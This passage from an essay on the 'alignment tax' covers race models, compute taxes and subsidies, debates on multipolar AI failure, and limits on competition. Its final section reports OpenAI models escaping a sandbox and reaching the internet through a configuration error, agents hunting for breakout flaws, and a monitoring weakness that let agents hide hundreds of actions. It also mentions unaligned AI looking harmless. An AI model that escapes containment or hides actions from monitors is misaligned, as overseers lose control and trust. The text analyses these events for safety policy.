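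A promise would not be enough, however, because each team could gain by breaking it. If two teams know nothing about capabilities, and e and µ are both 1, then without a promise each chooses a safety level of 50% and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both keep a promise of total safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that breaks the promise does best by lowering its safety to about 82%. It then wins two thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.544, while the honest team's falls to 0.333 and the chance of disaster rises to 12%.

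A team gains only 0.044 by cheating, so a modest penalty would deter it if inspectors always caught cheating. If they caught it one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 0.44, nearly everything an honest team expects to get from the race. Even a small gain from cheating can therefore require a large penalty if cheating is hard to detect.

Enforcement requires information, and in this model information often makes the race more dangerous. But the harmful information is about capability, so a law could let auditors check each team's safety while keeping its capability secret. Whether sharing capability information is harmful also depends on the model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except when the race is highly competitive and a team is almost certain to win if it cuts corners.

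Armstrong and colleagues also suggested building trust between teams, encouraging them to merge, and favouring kinds of AI research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. These suggestions are meant for teams that all fear the same disaster. An unaligned AI might not mind a disaster for humans, so the model is more useful for understanding how developers might release such a system than for working out how to restrain it afterwards.

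### Charging more for computing power

A government may find it easier to see who buys computer chips than to measure how carefully someone uses them. Jensen and colleagues therefore asked whether changing the price of computing power would make developers safer. In their model, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. If it uses X_p for performance and X_s for safety, then

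performance p = B × X_p^β

safety s = A × X_s^α ÷ p^θ

Here A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing power. The odds against causing a disaster are s, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The parameter θ is the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer spends more on safety. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance.

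If a developer uses c times as much computing power for each purpose, s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, quadrupling both amounts halves s, so a 90% chance of avoiding disaster falls to 82%. If θ is 0.5 instead, the same increase raises the 90% chance to 93%.

Higher prices make developers buy less computing power. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that this improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that safety gets harder faster than extra computing power can compensate. (Their introduction reverses this condition, but the derivation is clear.) If θ is lower, more expensive chips make AI more dangerous. A chip tax that everyone pays is therefore a poor substitute for making everyone pay for alignment. Once unaligned systems are competing, the tax also does nothing for humanity's odds, because it slows both sides equally.

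Governments could instead give one developer cheaper computing power. A large enough subsidy makes the risk of disaster as small as one likes, because competitors can't keep up and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. The result for large subsidies assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that would want powerful AI sooner even without competitors might spend some of the subsidy on speed.

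Choosing which developer to subsidise is surprisingly hard. With a low θ, helping the more productive of two developers can put pressure on the weaker one to cut corners on safety. With a high θ, both are reluctant to spend on safety, and a bigger lead lets the stronger one be more careful. In one of the paper's high-θ examples, where the subsidy halves the price for one developer, the safest choice is to subsidise neither.

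Subsidising the more cautious developer can also backfire. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the developer who thinks safety is difficult, provided the other thinks it is much easier. If their views are closer, helping the one who thinks safety is difficult often reduces safety. When the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often safer, because that developer feels less pressure to race once it is ahead, and the more worried one doesn't give up as much safety to catch up.

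Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held in every case they tried, but they did not prove these results. The model also has only one round, so it can't show whether a developer that wins by being careless uses the profits to be careless again.

One extension they proposed comes closer to equalising the alignment tax. A supplier of computing power could offer a discount only to developers who commit to a certain level of safety. The discount would have to cover the cost of the safety work, and the supplier would have to check that the developer does it. Governments could require the same work by law, but Jensen and colleagues pointed out that a country may regulate too little because it wants its own developers to beat those of other countries. British companies faced a similar problem under the Bribery Act, losing some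 business to competitors without British operations.

### Would AI systems agree to keep paying?

Advanced AI might make such agreements easier, since it could help negotiate them and check compliance. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, was not sure this would happen in time. His 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* presents stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or system being the cause.

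One story involves a "production web" of automated companies. In the comments on the post, Critch described how companies might get there even if their AI managers started out well aligned. Each manager regularly checks with the board of directors that it is still doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the manager to hold fewer of them. The manager may warn that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, but the board accepts this to keep up with competitors. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they don't manage to strike a deal.

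These meetings are an alignment tax that each company would accept if the others did. Christiano thought that an AI manager that let this happen was misaligned. An aligned one would tell the board where things were heading and ask for help avoiding that outcome. Another commenter expected many such managers to reach the same conclusion independently and negotiate an agreement. Another suggestion was that AI systems bad at cooperating might modify themselves to be better at it, if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same.

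Critch replied that an AI manager can be well aligned with its board and still fail at bargaining with other companies, and that antitrust law can hinder such bargains. He therefore thought an additional researcher could do more good by working on how AI-run companies and countries can cooperate than by reducing the alignment tax.

They also disagreed about how much companies would gain by neglecting people. Christiano thought the cost of preserving human values was extremely low, unless alignment turned out to be hard. He imagined someone who saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99%, and estimated that their share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, their share would fall by only about 31%, which helps his case. After the economy had doubled 100 times, however, their share would have fallen by about 94%.

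Critch answered that small advantages might never be alarming enough to cause a political response. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group begins to favour efficiency over those values, which makes that culture more productive. The other culture then copies the group's methods to avoid falling behind. He thought the production-focused parts of the two cultures might end up cooperating with each other better than the cultures themselves did.

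Christiano couldn't see why they would. An American widget company that gives its methods to a Chinese competitor earns less than one that sells them. Companies in a production web would face the same bargaining problems as everyone else. Critch thought that two automated monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both benefited. They did not settle this, and Critch planned to address the confusion in a new post.

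Shulman, who had worked on the race model with Armstrong and Bostrom, doubted that competing boards of directors would be allowed to destroy the world. Governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. The United States then produced over $20 trillion a year, or over $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan, and China produced over $14 trillion. He thought these powers were few enough to reach an agreement and rich enough to accept a large alignment tax while staying ahead of smaller actors. AI advisers that were honest about the danger would give these governments' leaders a strong reason to agree.

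His argument requires advisers aligned well enough not to lie about the risk of extinction, so cooperation does not remove the need for alignment. It also requires the leading powers to act before AI lets small countries or companies match them. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that humanity would die out this century because competing cultures gave up control of their AI.

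Another participant described how leaders could fail without knowing they were taking a great risk. They might see that their AI is better than people at many things and wrongly assume it is also good at military bargaining. Rival systems could then commit to retaliating instantly, each convinced that this would prevent war, and start one too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman answered that AI capable enough to be given such power should be able to forecast the danger. That seems plausible, but the leaders would need some way to test those forecasts before relying on them.

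### The dangers of constraining competition

In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separated two problems that people often confuse in these debates. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off. For example, two countries may both want fewer weapons but build more because each fears the other. Agreements can help because everyone wants to escape the competition. In the second, one side's values give it an advantage, and it likes things as they are. Agents that want only to consume and expand have no reason to sign a treaty that limits either.

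Critch's boards have the first problem, because all of them would rather keep the meetings. The second problem would remain even if technical alignment were free. Carlsmith described a separate tax that comes from the content of good values. A perfectly aligned AI given values that forbid lying and stealing can't use strategies that require either.

Since a deal won't work with such rivals, the majority would have to prevent them from appearing or growing too strong. Carlsmith's examples include banning the creation of agents with those values and limiting space colonisation, reproduction, technological progress or military power. He found this frightening and compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

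Imposing limits on every competitor might also fail. Whoever enforces the limits needs great foresight, must avoid internal conflict, and must control selection at many levels at once. For example, a rule against companies that seek only growth would also have to cover departments within companies and individual AI systems within departments. People who pursue power to enforce the rules may come to value power for its own sake.

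An audience member pointed out that pure expansionists don't exist yet, and that the first expansionists will probably be only partly so. Carlsmith replied that the same questions about limiting competition apply to less extreme cases. In practice, mild cases are harder to regulate. A ban on AI that aims to burn galaxies would affect nobody else, but a ban on AI that puts somewhat too much weight on growth would cover many ordinary businesses.

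Enforcers powerful enough to stop any dangerous competitor could also stop harmless ones. Carlsmith mentioned the risks of totalitarian rule, stagnation, a uniform culture, and the problems of guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out and do their own work badly. He said that people who support central control tend to imagine the version they would choose and may get a much worse one.

These dangers have to be weighed against what unrestricted competition would produce. Carlsmith thought a world of expansionists might not be worthless, because they would need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and perhaps any sufficiently intelligent being that can reflect on itself is conscious. He was less hopeful that they would be kind to the weak. He tentatively concluded that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition.

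Another questioner asked whether a civilisation that limited its own competitiveness would lose to aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith conceded that it would lose, or at least get caught in a wasteful arms race, though he guessed that no aliens were within reach. The objection is more pressing on Earth, because a country that restrains only its own AI developers has actual competitors abroad, and they may be unrestrained.

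Carlsmith also admitted that his argument gave him an unfair advantage, because he could choose whichever rival would beat good values. Real competition might never produce that rival. In that case, a majority could wait and restrict particular systems when they become dangerous, which would need much less control than policing values in general. The majority would need good warning of the danger, though, and an unaligned AI would have a strong incentive to look harmless.

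### OpenAI's pauses

Developers sometimes slow down for safety before a law requires it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI also barred internet access before resuming training on 1 October.

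This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It covered reinforcement learning and OpenAI's internal use of its most advanced models, so the company's researchers presumably also worked more slowly.

The delay formula gives a rough estimate of how much an 11-day pause could weaken the aligned side in a contest over resources. If the aligned side stood still while its rival doubled every four months, the odds would fall from 99:1 to about 93:1. If the rival doubled every week, they would fall to about 33:1, though humans would still hold 97%. OpenAI spent the time improving its security, so it didn't stand still. The restrictions on internet access may matter more in the long run. If they permanently slow research, they are a rate tax, whereas the pause was a one-time delay.

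Not all of this was a cost of alignment. The tests revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. A developer with no interest in alignment would also want to fix such a flaw. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it may also have feared lawsuits or lost customers.

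The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to give up some training time, but none of these reports shows that it lost customers, revenue or market share to competitors that kept training. Showing such a loss would require comparing OpenAI's later sales and model releases with those of competitors, and accounting for everything else that changed in the meantime. The effect of an 11-day gap might be impossible to detect. A company's willingness to accept a short delay after an embarrassing incident is also weak evidence that it would accept a disadvantage lasting years.

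Competitors who might match such a pause would want to know that OpenAI's safety work was real. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. Competitors therefore still had to rely on OpenAI's own account of those fixes.
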